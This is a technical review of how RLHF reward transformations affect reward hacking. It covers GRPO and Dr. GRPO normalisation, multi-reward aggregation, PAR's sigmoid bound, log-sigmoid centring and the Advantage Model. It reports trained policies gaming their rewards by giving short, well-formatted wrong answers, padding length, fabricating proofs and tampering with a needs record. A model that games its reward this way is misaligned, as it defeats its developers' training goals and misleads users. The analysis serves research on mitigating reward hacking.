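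PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, human annotators preferred the PPO-max model in 62% of comparisons and the SFT model in 5%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. Zheng and colleagues say they aimed for stability more than for the best final performance. The recipe's results don't show how much of the gain came from normalisation.

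Clipping and the KL penalty work well together because they limit how far a policy can move from the reference model and still improve on it. Clipped rewards span at most $2\delta$, so no policy can gain more than that over the reference model. Once the policy's KL divergence from the reference model exceeds $2\delta/\beta$, the penalty is larger than any possible gain, and the policy scores worse on the objective than the reference model. For $\delta=0.3$ and $\beta=0.05$, the bound is 12. It holds throughout training, even if the running mean drifts upwards. The bound grows with the range of the scores if rewards are not clipped, and there is no such bound without the penalty. A policy can still exploit the reward model at a small KL divergence, so the bound does not guarantee good answers.

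### Normalising within a group

GRPO normalises over the $G$ responses to a single prompt:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Many of the adjustments described so far have no effect on these advantages. Fu and colleagues prove this for any linear rescaling $\hat r=ar+b$ with $a>0$. The mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $as$, so

$$\frac{ar_i+b-(a\mu+b)}{as}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}.$$

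Setting a zero point, dividing by a running standard deviation and min-max scaling are all linear transformations, so they don't change GRPO's advantages, whereas clipping and other non-linear transformations do. As expected, the curves for plain, normalised and min-max rewards were very similar in the GRPO runs.

The drawback of this invariance is that GRPO ignores whether the differences within a group are large enough to be meaningful. Two responses with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 have a mean of 0.505 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 10. A gap of 0.01 corresponds to a predicted preference of only 50.25% and may be entirely due to error in the reward model. A learned reward model almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score, so even a group of equally good answers produces a full-sized update.

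As the standard deviation of a group's scores approaches zero, the factor that multiplies the score differences grows without limit (it is 200 in the example above), but the normalised advantages stay bounded. Their squares always average 1, and none can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 in a group of eight. *REINFORCE++* is therefore slightly misleading when it describes the advantage as exploding.

GRPO usually puts its KL penalty in the loss, where it is not divided by the group's standard deviation as the rewards are. In units of the raw score, the penalty's effective strength for each prompt is then $\beta$ times that standard deviation. As the policy settles on one kind of answer and the scores move closer together, the penalty weakens relative to a given difference in score.

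**Dr. GRPO.** Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a correction in 2025 under the name Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j.$$

Their argument concerned rewards of 0 or 1, as in mathematics. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out that, in large groups, dividing by this standard deviation makes GRPO maximise the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, whereas Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate $p$. The derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. An extra percentage point of success therefore counts about five times as much on a very hard or very easy prompt as on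 a medium one.

With respect to the log-odds of success, the gradient for a prompt with success rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO and $p(1-p)$ under Dr. GRPO. Both are largest at 50%. A prompt at 50% has about 5 times the gradient of a prompt at 1% under GRPO, and about 25 times under Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* therefore overstates its conclusion that GRPO responds most strongly to prompts with success rates near 0% or 100% and very little to those near 50%.

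Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's averaging of each response's loss over its tokens. With this averaging, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long, so the policy can reduce the per-token penalty by making wrong answers longer.

Both versions are biased. Training often discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, since their advantages are all zero. The remaining groups are not representative. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, its average success rate in the groups of eight that remain is about 15%, so the group mean is too high a baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of bias but does not eliminate it.

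**Combining group and batch.** With a learned reward model, Dr. GRPO avoids magnifying tiny differences in score, but its advantages again depend on the scale of the scores, as they do in PPO. It also lacks GRPO's limit on outliers, so if seven responses score 1 and a hacked one scores 9, the hacked response has an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. A second version of *REINFORCE++* subtracts the group's mean and then normalises over the batch. The table shows the advantage of the better response in a batch of two prompts, one with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 and the other with scores of 0 and 4.

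| Method | Scores 0.50 and 0.51 | Scores 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1 | +1 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.005 | +2 |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | +0.004 | +1.41 |

The combined method removes reward offsets between prompts, keeps small differences small and is unaffected by rescaling the whole reward model. Some prompts still have a wider spread of rewards than others.

Tests with verifiable rewards favour batch normalisation, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. When the policy used Python tools to solve mathematical problems, the combined version averaged 24.1% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO, but it also used a different estimate of the KL divergence. *REINFORCE++* cites an outside comparison, ScaleRL, in which batch normalisation was slightly better than group normalisation.

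The only test with a learned reward model compared the basic version of REINFORCE++, which samples one response per prompt, with GRPO, which sampled four. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, the basic version scored 46.7 and GRPO scored 46.8. GRPO's KL divergence rose faster, which *REINFORCE++* interprets as a sign of reward hacking. This is weak evidence because the final scores were almost identical.

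### Adding up several rewards

Many training runs add several rewards together before normalising. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that this can lead to reward hacking even when each reward is valid. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics using GRPO, with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the reward for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 of the 3 possible points.

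Normalising the total cannot correct this. Suppose six of eight responses are well formatted but have the wrong answer, and each scores a total of 2. Another is right in every respect and scores 3, and the last has the right answer but fails on format and length and scores 1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the last response gets an advantage of −2, while the six wrong ones get 0.

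GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them up, so that a reward with a larger spread does not dominate. In this example, GDPO would not help the last response. Correctness contributes +1.73, but format and length contribute −2.65 each, because few responses fail these easy tests, and rare failures have large normalised values. Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training, giving more weight to a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model scored 55.9%.

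| Algorithm | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 60.7% |
| GDPO | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| PPO | 54.3% | 57.8% |

With equal weights, all three algorithms made the model less accurate than it was before training, though separate normalisation avoided most of the loss seen under GRPO. Under GRPO, adaptive weights raised accuracy but worsened format and length. The average of the three measures, which resembles the training reward, was 66.8 with adaptive weights and 75.4 with equal weights, even though the equal-weights run had learned to give wrong answers.

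Yuan and colleagues also tested three learned rewards, for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The rewards tended to rise together, and adaptive weights improved the average score by only about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. The same reward model provided both the training rewards and the final scores, so the test could not have detected exploitation of that model.

### Reward hacking without a critic

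Fu and colleagues report no reward hacking under GRPO with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and five responses per prompt. They attribute this to GRPO's lack of a critic. In their plain PPO runs, large rewards made the critic's loss unstable, and they suspect that the resulting errors in the advantages led to overly aggressive updates. However, the GRPO runs may not have been entirely stable. They showed the slight late decline already mentioned, and in the caption to the GRPO graph, Fu and colleagues describe one method as slightly better "before collapse".

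In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found reward hacking in training without a critic. They trained policies with Dr. GRPO and used a separate gold reward model to measure win rates against reference answers. On a summarisation task, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model started at 15.7%, peaked at 55.8% and ended at 21.0% after 2,000 steps. The proxy reward kept rising as the gold reward collapsed. This run used groups of 8 responses, and runs with groups of 4 and 16 ended at similar win rates of 26.2% and 23.2%.

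However, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained for 500 steps with a KL penalty ten times as strong, improved from 27.3% to 66.9% on the same task. Its score on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, fell from 37.8% to 26.9%.

These results show that reward hacking does not require a critic, but they don't directly contradict Fu and colleagues, who used standard GRPO. Under Dr. GRPO, a response that scores far above the rest of its group has a correspondingly large advantage, while GRPO limits that advantage. The two studies also used different reward models, tasks and KL penalties.

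In other experiments, reward hacking also occurred under standard GRPO. The gold reward collapsed when Zhang and colleagues gave the proxy reward artificially heavy tails. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs, the total reward rose under GRPO as accuracy fell. With equal weights, PPO lost far less accuracy than GRPO, even though PPO has a critic. Gao and colleagues also saw the gold reward peak and then fall under best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no critic or training. An unstable critic may still have made the collapse in Fu and colleagues' PPO runs faster or more severe. Testing this would require running PPO and GRPO against the same reward model and comparing their gold rewards at equal KL divergence.

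Ono and colleagues trace reward hacking to advantages with the wrong sign. During their Dr. GRPO runs, the proxy and gold reward models disagreed increasingly often about whether a response was better or worse than its group's average. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change in the reward model. Dividing a group's centred scores by a positive number does not change any of these signs.

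## Bounding the reward with a sigmoid

Clipping a reward at a set distance from the running mean only delays reward hacking, because the limit rises with the policy's own scores. Fu and colleagues measure each score from a fixed point instead. They published their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), in 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. A frozen copy of the SFT model writes $M$ reference answers to each prompt, and the policy's reward is

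$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m})\big).$$

The subtraction gives a centred reward and removes the prompt offset. The sigmoid then keeps the result between 0 and 1.

### A reward that flattens out

The table applies PAR to the length example, with a single reference answer of 100 words.

| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
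| True reward | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| Centred reward | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| PAR reward | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.998 |

Lengthening the answer from 100 to 200 words raises the raw score by 2, as does lengthening it from 300 to 400. The first change improves the answer and raises the PAR reward by 0.38, while the second makes the answer much worse and raises the PAR reward by only 0.016.

The sigmoid keeps the order of the answers but changes the strength of the incentive to pad relative to the KL penalty. Suppose all four lengths are equally likely under the reference model and $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy under PAR makes a 200-word answer 45 times as likely as a 100-word one, but a 400-word answer only 3.2 times as likely as a 200-word one. With the raw score, the two factors are $e^{2/\beta}$ and $e^{4/\beta}$, so the second factor is larger at every penalty strength.

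However, Fu and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.005. At that value, the optimal policy under PAR is about 14 billion times as likely to give the 400-word answer as the 200-word one. Any benefit in such a case must come from approaching a bad optimum more slowly, and Fu and colleagues accept that reward hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough.

### The reward as a probability of winning

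By the Bradley-Terry formula, the PAR reward is the reward model's estimate of how likely the policy's answer is to beat the SFT model's. Its average is the predicted preference $\bar p$ from the section on monitoring, so the policy now trains directly on $\bar p$. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the SFT model has an expected reward of 0.5, and no policy can exceed that by more than 0.5.

Maximising win probability favours consistent policies. Suppose one policy always gets a centred reward of 1, while another gets 6 half the time and −2 otherwise. The second has a higher average centred reward (2 against 1) but a lower average PAR reward (0.56 against 0.73). A few answers with very high centred rewards therefore cannot make up for many poor ones, which also rules out the heavy-tailed catastrophe described earlier.

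The estimate can be no more accurate than the reward model, which ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly in these experiments. The model's predicted preference stopped matching the judge's win rate at about 0.8 (a centred reward of 1.39). Beyond that point, a policy can gain at most another 0.2.

### Contrastive rewards and log-sigmoid centring

Two methods from 2024 also subtract a reference score. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, use the per-prompt centring described in the previous section, without a bound. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take the logarithm of the sigmoid of the centred reward:

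$$r_{\mathrm{log\text{-}sigmoid}}=\log\sigma\big(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

With the same single reference score, the three formulas give these rewards:

| Centred reward | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Log-sigmoid | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.002 |
| PAR | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The log-sigmoid and PAR are almost the same curve, shifted by 1, well above the reference, but they differ greatly below it. An answer whose reward relative to the reference improves from −4 to −2 gains 1.89 under the log-sigmoid and only 0.10 under PAR.

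Shen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with contrastive rewards and compared them with plain PPO. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people judged the pairs on which it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The contrastive policies' win rate exceeded their loss rate by 17.7 percentage points on harmlessness, 23.0 on helpfulness, 28.0 on summarisation and 6.1 on a separate safety dataset. However, Shen and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its reward on validation prompts. This favours hacked checkpoints if there are any, which may explain some of plain PPO's deficit.

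Their explanation for the gain is that the method penalises uncertain scores. For rewards of 0 or 1, they give the expected contrastive reward as

$$(1-c_0-c_1)\cdot P(r\ne r_{\mathrm{ref}})\cdot(2p-1),$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the reward model's error rates on bad and good answers, and $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that are truly good. More errors would then mean a smaller reward. The formula does not hold in general, though. Take a reward model without errors and a policy identical to the SFT model, with 80% good answers. The two rewards have the same average, so the expected difference is 0, but the formula gives $0.32\times0.6=0.19$. A simpler explanation is that centring removes the prompt offset, which leaves less noise in the updates and less for the critic to learn.

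**Log-sigmoid centring.** Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call an answer good if it would be preferred to a reference answer. They derived their formula from the goal of training a policy to write what the SFT model would if it produced only good answers. That policy's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy for a reward $u$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u}$, so $u$ has to be $\log P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$, which is the log-sigmoid of the centred reward.

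Logarithms also make it easy to combine rewards. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Each answer's two raw scores, measured relative to the references, have the same sum. If the two judgements are independent, each answer's log-sigmoid rewards add up to the logarithm of its chance of beating the reference on both, which is 81% for the first answer and 45% for the second. At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy then makes the first answer 1.8 times as likely.

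For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores for each prompt. For harmlessness, they based it on variations of "I can't answer that". They trained a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO at many penalty strengths and compared runs at equal KL divergence. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every divergence, according to two judges, so a stronger KL penalty alone cannot explain the gain. Policies trained on the transformed reward also wrote fewer answers as lists and less often told users to consult a professional.

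Centring alone changed nothing, whereas Shen and colleagues reported gains. The log-sigmoid alone made the results worse, because the reward model's zero is arbitrary. If zero is too low for a prompt, the transformed reward flattens before the answers are good. If it is too high, the curve is almost a straight line.

### Ceilings and other curves

The simplest bound is a ceiling, $\min(r,c)$. Fu and colleagues reduced reward hacking with fixed caps of this kind on the raw reward. In the length example, a ceiling of 2.83 would stop the incentive at exactly 200 words, while a ceiling of 5 would keep it until just over 300. Choosing the right ceiling requires knowing where the reward model goes wrong.

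The sigmoid also applies the same ceiling to every prompt. With a prompt offset of 5, even a poor answer may already be at that ceiling. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) makes a related objection to a single reward target, arguing that prompts differ in the highest reward they allow, so aiming for the same value on all of them encourages shortcuts where that value is out of reach.

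Fu and colleagues compared several curves and concluded that a reward should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. Centred versions gave higher win rates than uncentred ones, in line with the earlier ablation. A shifted curve, $\sigma(3(z-3))$ for a centred reward $z$, gave slow learning at first and led to reward hacking later. This curve is an extreme case, since it rises by only 0.05 between centred rewards of 0 and 2 but by 0.90 between 2 and 4, where PAR rises by 0.10. Most of its rise therefore comes after the point where the reward model's predictions had stopped matching the judge. The result is good evidence against a steep slope there, but it provides little evidence on how gradually a curve should level off.

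### The comparison with seven other methods

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other methods, using PPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model and two datasets, UltraFeedback-Binarized and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Three of these methods change the reward model by averaging the weights of five reward models, adding a separate output for length (*ODIN*), or penalising large scores. The other four transform the scores through min-max scaling, log-sigmoid centring, running normalisation or running clipping. PAR used ten reference answers per prompt, though using one worked about as well.

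Within one epoch on UltraFeedback, proxy rewards rose and win rates judged by DeepSeek-V3 fell for plain PPO and five of the competing methods. Min-max scaling and averaged reward models did better. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after that epoch.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate after one epoch |
|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| Averaged reward models | 60.7% |
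| Plain PPO | about 0% |

The lead over min-max scaling is 3.8 points here, but the abstract gives at least 5 for AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 70% has a margin of error of about 3 points.

The methods differ little at their best checkpoints, where all the win rates lie between 69% and 72%. Plain PPO therefore reached a policy about as good as PAR's best before further training ruined it. A developer who judged every checkpoint and kept the best would have ended up with a similarly good model under any of the methods.

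PAR makes the choice of checkpoint matter less. Suppose a plain run stays near its best for two of its ten checkpoints and a PAR run for seven. A developer who picks a checkpoint at random has a 20% chance of getting a good model from the plain run and a 70% chance from the PAR run. In a later revision of their paper, Fu and colleagues describe the effect on peak performance as limited and the longer stopping window as the main benefit. They also suggest stopping when the reward curve levels off. That worked in their runs, but a bounded reward levels off whether or not the answers are good, so developers still need a judge to evaluate the answers.

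**Stronger penalties as an explanation.** Like min-max scaling, PAR shrinks the reward while $\beta$ stays the same, which strengthens the KL penalty relative to the raw score. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at a centred reward of 0 and 0.018 at 4, so the effective KL coefficient rises from 0.005 to 0.02 at the start of training, and to about 0.28 for an answer 4 points above the reference. Min-max scaling is linear and still came close to PAR, which suggests that much of PAR's lead over plain PPO comes from the stronger penalty.

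Log-sigmoid centring is the most surprising failure, since it had done well in the earlier work with PaLM 2. Differences in models and penalty strengths may explain this. The formula also differs from PAR in that its reference is a high percentile of the SFT model's scores, so the reward flattens later, and it has no lower limit, so a very bad answer still gives the critic a large target. Fu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the reward should be "upper bounded", a condition the log-sigmoid meets, but they changed this to "bounded" in the 2026 version.

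The later revision repeats the PPO comparison on HH-RLHF with four base models and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2, plain PPO began to hack the reward after about 1,500 steps, and its win rate fell to zero. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy also collapsed under plain PPO. PAR remained stable on both models and kept Llama's win rate above 60%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, plain PPO did not collapse, and PAR helped little.

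Two of the researchers also judged 200 of the comparisons between PAR policies and reference answers. One put the policies' win rate at 70.0% and the other at 71.5%, compared with 68.5% when GPT-5-nano was the judge. They agreed with GPT-5-nano on about three quarters of the pairs, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (78%).

### What the two theorems prove

Fu and colleagues support PAR with two results about variance. The first concerns the return $G_t$, the total reward from token $t$ onwards that the critic learns to predict. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, then

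$$\mathrm{Var}(G_t)\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The January 2026 version gives the discount in the experiments as 1.0, which makes the bound infinite, and the later revision gives 0.999, which makes it one million. Neither bound is informative about a reward between 0 and 1.

A better bound follows from the fact that only the last token receives the reward model's score. With $\gamma=1$, the return is the PAR reward minus $\beta D_t$, where $D_t$ is the sum of the log-ratios in the KL penalty from token $t$ onwards. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and the standard deviation of a difference is at most the sum of the two standard deviations. Therefore

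$$\mathrm{sd}(G_t)\le\tfrac12+\beta\,\mathrm{sd}(D_t).$$

If $\beta$ is 0.005 and $D_t$ has a standard deviation of 20, the return's standard deviation is at most 0.6. So a bounded reward limits the variance of the return, as long as the KL term doesn't vary too much.

The same bound holds for min-max scaling and for any other reward between 0 and 1. The bound also doesn't show that the critic's task is easier. Dividing all rewards and the KL penalty by 10 cuts the critic's squared error by a factor of 100 without improving its predictions. The lower critic loss that Fu and colleagues report for PAR is partly due to this kind of rescaling. The fraction of the return's variance that the critic fails to predict would be a fairer measure.

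The second theorem concerns a noisy labeller who compares the policy's answer with the reference and gives a reward of 1 with probability $\sigma(z)$ and 0 otherwise. Among all rewards whose average for each answer is $\sigma(z)$, the constant $\sigma(z)$ gives the policy gradient the lowest variance. At $z=2$, for example, the labeller's reward has a variance of 0.105, while a fixed reward of 0.88 has zero variance.

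The theorem is correct, but it compares the sigmoid only with noisier estimates of the same quantity. The same proof works for any other function of the score, such as the raw score or a capped score, since each has the lowest variance among rewards that average to it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a sigmoid to another shape. It also excludes baselines, because subtracting one changes the average reward, even though this can lower the variance further.

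### Where the threshold should be

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a shape for the reward from an explicit goal. It models training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other reacts. A developer first chooses a reward between 0 and $B$ for each response, and the policy then maximises that reward minus the KL penalty. The developer aims to maximise the resulting policy's average utility $U$, measured by the original score $r$.

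Suppose the policy gives response $y$ probability $\pi(y)$. Raising that response's shaped reward changes the average utility at the rate

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial r_{\mathrm{shaped}}(y)}=\frac1\beta\,\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-U\big).$$

The derivative is positive for responses with above-average utility and negative for those with below-average utility. The best bounded reward is therefore a step function that equals $B$ above a threshold and 0 below it, where the threshold is the average utility of the resulting policy. Suppose four equally likely responses have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With $B/\beta=1$, the threshold is 1.96 and the top two responses receive the full reward. With $B/\beta=2$, the threshold is 2.42 and only the top response does. Both thresholds are higher than the original average score of 1.5.

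A step is very sensitive to small score differences near the threshold, so Wang, Lin and colleagues replace it with the sigmoid $B\,\sigma(\alpha(r-m))$, where $m$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets the steepness. PAR with a single reference answer is the case $B=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $m=r_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested their version only on methods that use a reward to steer a model's choice of tokens without training the model. The table shows average scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with two of these methods.

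| Reward | Reward-guided search | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Ceiling | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid around the mean reference score | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Sigmoid around the optimal threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

They attribute the ceiling's weaker results to the way it treats all high-scoring answers equally. But ceilings did limit reward hacking in a separate test of reward-guided search. When the raw reward strongly influenced the choice of tokens, GPT-4 rated fewer than 40% of the answers as equal to or better than the unsteered model's. Ceilings of 2 and 5 lowered the reward and raised that share.

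The theory assumes that the original score is the user's true utility, so it shows how to raise that score within a bound, not how to guard against errors in it. A check with a second reward model is more relevant to reward hacking. Wang, Lin and colleagues steered with one reward model and scored the answers with another, and the optimal threshold still beat the raw score in all three tests. The gain ranged from 0.06 to 0.31 and was smallest for a pair of reward models that disagreed on 40% of comparisons.

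### The costs of a bound

A bounded reward gives a weak signal among good answers. When the centred reward rises from 4 to 6, PAR's reward rises by only 0.016, whether the answer has really improved or has just been padded, as in the length example. If the SFT model is weak on some prompt, many mediocre answers may already have centred rewards that high, and the policy then gets little signal to improve further. The sigmoid is equally flat at the other end. A policy that has fallen to −6 also gains only 0.016 by recovering to −4, whereas the log-sigmoid would give it almost 2 points.

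The choice of reference answer also affects how much a prompt counts in training. Suppose the policy writes two answers with scores of 1 and 3. If the single reference answer scores 2, their PAR rewards are 0.27 and 0.73, a gap of 0.46. If it scores −2, the rewards are 0.95 and 0.99, a gap of 0.04. Averaging over both references gives a gap of 0.25, so using several reference answers makes the reward less dependent on any one sample. A single reference still did well in the experiments, perhaps because these differences average out over thousands of prompts.

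Some recipes use a reference that changes as the policy trains. *RRC* (2026) describes a common method in which the reward is the probability a generative reward model assigns to the response being better than the current policy's most likely answer. This reward also lies between 0 and 1, but it does not flatten as the policy improves. Once the policy in the length example typically writes 300 words, a 400-word answer has a centred reward of 2 and still gains the full 0.38 over a typical one. A fixed reference avoids this sustained incentive to write longer answers, but its training signal weakens as the policy improves.

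GRPO partly undoes the bound too. Linear rescaling of the reward doesn't change its advantages. A sigmoid does, because it is nonlinear, but dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the differences that the sigmoid shrank. For answers of 200, 300 and 400 words, the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 with the raw score and −1.40, +0.55 and +0.85 with PAR, so the longest answer still has the largest advantage. PPO normalises advantages over many prompts at once, so prompts whose answers are already far above the reference have less influence than the others. GRPO's normalisation within each group may be why PAR made only a slight difference in the GRPO runs of Fu and colleagues.

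A bound also gives no protection when the policy can reach the maximum reward by a shortcut. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied small grid-world tasks with a hand-designed reward for reducing an agent's needs, which limits the total reward the agent can collect in an episode. Agents trained with PPO learned to tamper with the record of their needs instead of meeting them. Language models can find other shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive exactly the same score. If they do, any function of that score, bounded or not, gives both the same reward for a given prompt.

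## The Advantage Model and selective rehearsal

PAR leaves the reward model as it is and transforms its scores afterwards. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023), Peng, Song and colleagues at Tencent instead changed how the reward model learns, so that its scores are centred and moderate in size. They call their version the Advantage Model. To limit forgetting, they combined it with selective rehearsal, in which the policy also trains on some of its own best answers from before PPO.

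### Score differences between tasks

An ordinary reward model gave markedly different average scores to the 61 kinds of task in Peng and colleagues' preference data. Their main example is code generation and question answering, which they had expected to have similar score distributions. They think PPO may carry response patterns from coding over to question answering because those patterns earned higher rewards. They doubt that normalising the scores prevents this, since the means and variances fluctuate during training.

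The policy cannot choose a coding prompt over a factual one, so any such transfer must happen through the parameters all tasks share. In the earlier batch of two prompts, subtracting the batch mean gives both coding answers positive advantages. The update then reinforces whatever the two answers have in common, such as code blocks, which could also affect factual answers.

Differences in average reward between tasks cancel out of the expected update, so they can carry a habit from one task to another only through sampling noise, critic errors or clipping. Differences in how widely rewards vary are a more plausible cause because they do not cancel out. If the scores for coding prompts vary more widely, the style they reward has more influence on the model's responses to other prompts.

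Peng and colleagues give no measurements of habits spreading from one task to another. They could have tested for this by counting code blocks in answers to factual questions during training, or by adding a constant to the coding scores of a reward model that otherwise worked well. They do report that PPO remained unstable when they normalised scores with a moving average. This fits their diagnosis, because one average cannot remove differences between tasks, but it would also fit most other causes of reward hacking. Reward hacking also doesn't require several tasks, since Ono and colleagues observed it in policies trained only to summarise, using scores with each group's mean subtracted.

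### A score relative to what was expected

The Advantage Model's score is the reward for a response minus the expected reward for its prompt:

$$a(x,y)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi'}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi'(y'\mid x)}\,r(x,y')\Big].$$

Here $\pi'$ is the older policy that wrote the responses in the comparison data, and $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy. The importance weight is the current policy's probability of giving a response divided by the older policy's, and it corrects for the difference between the two policies. For example, suppose the older policy gives an answer with a reward of 1 80% of the time and an answer with a reward of 3 the other 20%. Its average reward is 1.4. If the current policy gives each answer half the time, the weights are 0.625 and 2.5, and the weighted average is $0.8\times0.625\times1+0.2\times2.5\times3=2$, which is the current policy's expected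 reward.

Nobody can list every possible response, so Peng and colleagues use a learned estimate $e(x)$ of the current policy's expected reward. With comparison data from $K$ older policies, their working formula is

$$a(x,y)=r(x,y)-\frac{N-K}{N}\,e(x)-\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi'_k(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y),$$

where $N$ sets how much the current policy counts relative to the older ones. If a single older policy wrote the data and is the same as the current one, the formula reduces to $\frac{N-1}{N}\big(r(x,y)-e(x)\big)$, a slightly shrunken centred score. The Chinese data in their experiments come close to this case, because one SFT model wrote all the responses.

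When the policies differ, the weights can become very large. If every token of a 200-token response is 5% more likely under the current policy, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, and the formula subtracts the reward multiplied by this weight and divided by $N$. Peng and colleagues give no values for $N$ and $K$ and mention no limit on the weights, which makes this part of the method hard to reproduce.

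Despite its name, the Advantage Model does not replace the advantages inside PPO. PPO receives $a(x,y)$ in place of the ordinary reward model's score.

### What the bounds do

For a preferred answer with score $a_w$ and a rejected one with score $a_l$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(a_w-a_l)-\log\sigma(m-a_w)-\log\sigma(m+a_l).$$

The ranking term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The two bounding terms penalise high scores for the preferred answer and low scores for the rejected one. Peng and colleagues set the margin $m$ to 2.5 for every prompt, though they suspect that the best value depends on how hard a prompt's rewards are to learn.

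If people always prefer the same answer, the best gap under the ordinary loss is infinite. With the bounds, setting the derivatives with respect to $a_w$ and $a_l$ to zero gives

$$\sigma(a_l-a_w)=\sigma(a_w-m)=\sigma(-m-a_l).$$

The sigmoid always increases, so the three expressions in brackets must be equal. The solution is $a_w=m/3$ and $a_l=-m/3$. At a margin of 2.5, the scores are 0.83 and −0.83, a gap of 1.67, which corresponds to a preference probability of 84%. The scores therefore settle well short of the margin, because the penalties take effect long before the scores reach it.

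The bounds also shrink the gaps for pairs that people disagree on. The table gives the best gap for a pair of answers that appear in no other comparisons.

| Share of people who prefer the first answer | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap under the ordinary loss | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | infinite |
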